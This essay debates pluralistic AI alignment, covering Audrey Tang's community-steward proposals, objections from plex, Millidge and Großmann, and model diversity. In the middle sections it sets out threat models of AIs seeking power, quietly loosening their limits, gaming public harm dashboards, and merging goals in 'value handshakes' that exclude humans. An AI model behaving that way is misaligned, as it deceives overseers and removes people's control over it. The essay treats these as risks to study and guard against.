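Tang calls the event an "alignment assembly". Its subject, according to Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in *Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, was how to use AI against false information, including whether to strengthen the self-regulation of large platforms. The participants were not choosing an AI's values, and the result was a law for companies. The case shows that ordinary people can quickly agree on rules for a technology and that a government can act on them, but not that a model trained on their conclusions would follow them.

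Fraud is also an easy subject because almost nobody defends it. Taiwan's debate on same-sex marriage, another of Tang's examples, was a harder test. One side argued for the rights of two individuals, and the other worried about how a marriage affects the ties between two families. Mandarin has a separate word for each aspect of marriage. Tang says that once people saw they were arguing about different things, Taiwan could legalise weddings between individuals without imposing kinship on their families. So deliberation can sometimes settle a dispute about values without either side giving way. It worked here because the law could separate the two questions, but some disputes can't be divided, such as whether a frail parent should move in with family.

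### Access to AI and control over its values

The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam would get variety mainly by giving many people access to powerful AI. His *Two AI Futures to Choose From* contrasts a world run by one supremely capable system with a "plural" world, where almost everyone has powerful AI and people can check each other. In a November interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (Naam 2026), he gives several reasons to prefer the plural world. Defenders need good AI to secure their own websites. Competition between several companies reduces the risk of monopoly, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce it further. Laboratories could also use their AIs to test each other's.

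Naam was born in Egypt under a dictatorship. His father discovered how much the government had lied only after moving to America and reading uncensored books. This supports keeping rival sources, because a captured person may need one from outside. It also shows how hard such sources can be to reach, since his father had to move to another country to find them.

Naam admits that every technology does damage, but thinks the proposed controls could lead to totalitarianism. He would reconsider if he believed that a single model could pose a material risk of extinction. His argument therefore depends on how dangerous one bad system could be. Wide access makes people safer if millions of defenders can contain such a system, but every additional owner of a powerful model adds to the risk if one failure can't be undone.

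Control over a model's values matters more for epistemic capture than access to the model. In the AI Now interview, Tang says that a country that buys its own servers but runs a model with the values of Silicon Valley or Beijing has only distributed "the terminals" of a central authority. A billion people could each run a private copy of one model and all learn the same way of thinking from it. Open weights help because a community can retrain its copy, but most users will probably keep the default.

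Local control raises the question of who counts as the community. Zhang and Lu, in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, criticise attempts to give "Indigenous communities" or "Global South users" a voice as if each were a single unit with stable preferences. A well-paid programmer and an insecurely employed content moderator may live in the same country but have very different dealings with AI. Zhang and Lu propose "relational pluriversal alignment", where "pluriversal" refers to a world with many ways of knowing, none of them universal. They argue that people most exposed to harm from AI should have more say in it, and that developers should look at people's working conditions and dependence on platforms as well as their nationality or culture. They also argue that groups that share a risk should act together across borders.

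This would improve Tang's design, because a steward meant to speak for a whole town could easily end up speaking for its most powerful residents. But exposure to harm qualifies people to answer some questions better than others. Contractors in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour reviewing disturbing content know things about AI's harms that its customers don't, but this gives them no special authority on whether a son should take in his mother. Zhang and Lu describe their proposal as a critical lens more than a blueprint, and it doesn't explain how to weigh the claims of affected people who disagree.

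### Whether limited systems can survive competition

The main objection to Tang's plan is that limited AIs would lose to unlimited ones. A researcher known as plex raised it in comments on the talk, and the two then published a conversation about it.

Plex predicts that a capable AI with some control over its own development will seek more influence, because influence helps with almost any goal. On this view, limits on an AI are unstable, and its owners also have reasons to loosen them. A company whose AI may do anything will earn more than one whose AI needs permission, and many people would gladly tell a system to build them a billion-dollar company without supervising it. Even if no one intends harm, each person hands over a few more decisions for convenience, until people no longer control much.

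Competition could also reduce how much AI systems care for humans. Plex and Tang discuss Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which vastly intelligent Minds run spaceships and look after the people aboard. If such Minds competed for power, plex argues, those that devoted fewer resources to people would gradually overtake the rest. A rule that every ship must carry 100,000 humans would only lead the Minds to carry them using as few resources as possible.

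A small difference in growth rates can produce a large gap if it lasts. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal, and each could grow by 20 per cent a year if it reinvested all its surplus. One group spends a tenth of its surplus on looking after people, so it grows by 18 per cent. If the other group reinvests everything, it is 2.3 times as large after 50 years and 5.4 times as large after 100. This calculation assumes that looking after people earns nothing. If it attracted enough customers or allies to make up for the spending, the first group would keep up. A penalty on the other group could have the same effect.

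Finally, strong AIs might combine their goals. In a "value handshake", two AIs agree to act from then on as if they had a single set of goals, which weights each AI's original goals by its bargaining power. Both may prefer this to fighting. Humans couldn't easily take part and would have little to offer, so plex expects the AIs to leave them out. Many AIs with different values could then end up sharing one set of values that no human community had chosen.

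Tang responds to the point about profits by saying that governments have restricted lucrative technologies before. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out Freon and similar chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Tang says companies had no perfect substitutes ready, and the deadline forced them to develop some. Plex answers that the substitutes were reasonably good and cheap, and that nobody has held back a technology with nearly as much economic and strategic importance as AI. The precedent shows that such a treaty is possible, but countries would be much more tempted to break one on AI.

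Tang hopes for technology that makes defence easier than attack, so that a group of cooperating AIs could contain one that ignored its limits. Plex doubts that the group would notice the violation in time. Limits are a matter of degree, and a company can loosen them slightly and hide the change more easily than others can detect it.

Tang suggests public dashboards to reveal gradual harm, with measures such as "polarization per minute". Plex thinks these would help for a while, but that a strong enough AI would learn to keep the figures looking good while people suffered in ways nobody measured. This is another case of value capture, in which a whole society relies on the wrong measure.

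Tang would address the danger of merging by making human communities part of whatever grows. Tang cites symbiogenesis, the process by which bacteria became the mitochondria inside larger cells, and Ben Goertzel's "coherent blended volition". In Tang's version, people with different preferences negotiate an arrangement they can all live with, and an AI serves the relationships between them. Yudkowsky's proposal would instead have the AI predict what each person would want after long reflection. Plex replies that in a competitive world the humans would become an unnecessary part that the larger agent could discard.

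Plex proposes that the most powerful systems agree to protect certain values and punish any system that breaks the agreement. Plex reads the Culture this way, as many Minds with a shared commitment to sentient life. Protection against ruthless competition would then depend on a common standard among the most powerful systems, which many pluralists want to avoid. Tang's federation also needs a common standard, since its members must agree on what counts as a breach. Plex and Tang disagree mainly about how much the standard has to contain. Plex thinks a lasting solution requires a theory of alignment that still holds as AIs build more capable successors, while Tang thinks communities can work out enough of the standard locally and build upwards.

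Tang and plex came closer to agreeing on what to do now. Tang suggested a well-coordinated society might discover it couldn't safely build stronger AI, and stop. Plex agreed that this would count as winning, and afterwards called Tang's work on coordination one of the most useful approaches plex had seen.

Much of this concerns AIs that don't exist yet, and one commenter on Tang's talk questions how quickly they would converge on power-seeking. Updating a very large network may take so much energy that a collection of specialised systems does better. But the basic worry already applies to ordinary products. The town's care adviser has to compete with a general chatbot that also drafts letters, compares prices and remembers the family's history. If people find the chatbot more convenient, the adviser could lose its users even if no AI seeks power.

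### What competition preserves

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In a December 2025 talk, Millidge responded to the fear that AIs competing for resources would lose every value that didn't help them spread by pointing to plankton. They compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has replaced all the others. One reason is that when a species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it.

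Millidge adds that human kindness is a product of competition. People who cooperated did better than people who fought alone. Anger at cheats helped protect that cooperation, and cultures later turned these drives into ideas such as justice and honour. AIs in a similar position might develop values we would recognise.

This would happen only if the AIs had roughly equal power, since one that could defeat all the others together would have no need to cooperate. They would also need to gain from trade, remember how others had behaved, and communicate well. Their computing power would have to be limited too, because an AI that could always calculate the best moment to betray a partner would have no use for a rule such as "don't steal".

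Millidge acknowledges that AIs may not meet these conditions. They might merge, as plex expects. Empires stop growing partly because rulers can't trust distant generals, but an AI could send out exact copies of itself. The result might be "super-minds" and perhaps eventually a singleton. Millidge thinks its values might still be decent, since it would have to offer something to every mind that joined, but this reasoning doesn't cover anyone who isn't asked to join.

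Commenters on the talk objected that a society of machines could have trust, reputation and even something like friendship without extending any of it to people. One pointed to how humans have treated other animals, which don't have comparable power. Another distinguished valuing friendship for its own sake from being friendly only while it is useful. A commenter who appears to be Millidge conceded in reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AIs needn't include humans.

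The plankton are therefore good evidence that competition can preserve variety, but not that it will preserve the variety people care about. Millidge advises aligning as many AIs as possible, to different values if necessary, as long as those values overlap in ways that are good for people.

### When the parts are aligned and the whole is not

That advice assumes that many decent AIs will produce a decent society. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment doesn't carry over from individual AIs to the group they form. Even if each AI does what its users want, their interactions can produce something nobody wants. An AI that helps one person write to a public consultation does no harm, but if it helps everyone submit hundreds of comments, officials can't read them all.

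Großmann cites several experiments with groups of AI agents. In one, models trained to follow Claude's constitution met business goals better as an organisation than alone, but did worse on ethical criteria. In another, agents drifted towards the opposite of their default opinions because they conformed to each other. In a third, changing the order in which agents spoke could alter the group's decision, even with the same models and prompts.

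Großmann notes that these studies define alignment differently and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. The studies therefore don't prove that perfectly aligned agents can be harmful as a group, but developers can't build perfectly aligned agents anyway. For practical purposes, it is enough to know that good behaviour by a model acting alone is a poor guide to its behaviour in a group.

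The same thing could happen with knowledge. Suppose each of a hundred communities has an AI steward that does what its members want, and most members would rather not hear their beliefs attacked. Each steward learns to leave out other communities' criticisms. Each is aligned with its own community, but together they have removed one way the communities could correct each other.

Tang's horizontal alignment is meant to deal with such effects. But Großmann argues that aligning the group only moves the problem up a level, because the group then has to deal with other groups, institutions and changing incentives. A federation would have to keep checking its results at every level.

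### Whether many systems would really differ

Having many AI stewards offers little protection if they all make similar judgments. Few towns could train a large model from scratch, so most would adapt one from a handful of developers, and even rival developers' models give similar answers. Tang's examples have this weakness. Tang's colleagues worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that lets any community write its own code of conduct in plain language, but the model still interprets that code. If a parish wrote "respect what children owe their parents" and the model took this to mean being gentle about guilt, the parish's rule would be applied according to somebody else's understanding of it.

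A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the benefit of numbers. Suppose n equally accurate systems estimate the same fact, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as good as the average of this many independent systems:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

A thousand systems whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide as much information as about 3.3 independent systems, and adding another thousand would leave that figure at 3.3. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 would raise it to 9.9, so a few systems with different origins are more useful than many adaptations of one. The formula behind these figures applies to estimates of facts, not to values, but adding similar systems would fail to correct a shared blind spot about duty in much the same way.

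Real variety would therefore require different training text, different people to judge the answers, and perhaps different training methods, all of which cost money. Public funding could pay for some of it. Tang wants safety systems to share what they find, which makes sense for detecting images of child abuse, where everyone wants the same result. But stewards that shared moral advice would grow more alike, as the eleven advisers did when they consulted their own verdict.

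### Whether communities could still correct one another

Separation creates the opposite danger, that communities with very different AIs might have nothing to say to each other, as with the patchwork that Leibo and colleagues describe. A commenter on Tang's talk imagines a community whose AI has persuaded everyone in it that suffering is good. Should other AIs be allowed to take over that community? If not, should they be allowed to cut off its supplies, or to send it arguments over a network it has closed? A cruel community could also gain any such power to intervene and use it to change a kind one.

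Tang addresses a related worry, that a steward might lock in its community's values, by saying that the steward will respond as soon as the community decides to change. This is a good answer for a community that forms its own judgments, but a captured community wouldn't ask for a change, because its members would judge the steward by standards they had learned from it.

People who belong to several communities are the best protection against epistemic capture, since they carry criticisms from one to another. A child in a closed community belongs only to that one. Tang would guarantee everyone the right to contest, audit and leave, but this helps only those who know of somewhere else to go. The patchwork would have to insist that communities have contact with outsiders, and a federation could do the same while leaving most of each community's beliefs alone.

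Tang favours connecting communities through "bridging" systems such as Polis, which reward statements with support across groups. This calms arguments and reveals common ground. But a statement that corrects a community's mistake is often one the community hates at first. Slaveholders would have rejected the claim that slavery was a crime, so a bridging system would not have rewarded it. A federation that relied on bridging alone would be good at finding compromises but might be slow to discover that a whole community was wrong.

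Tang also mentions using AI to translate between moral vocabularies, such as turning "climate justice" into "creation care" for religious readers. This could help two groups work together on emissions. But "climate justice" is about what rich countries owe poor ones, while "creation care" is about what people owe God. Someone who read only the translation would learn that the other group shared their aim but miss the reasons that might have made them question their own.
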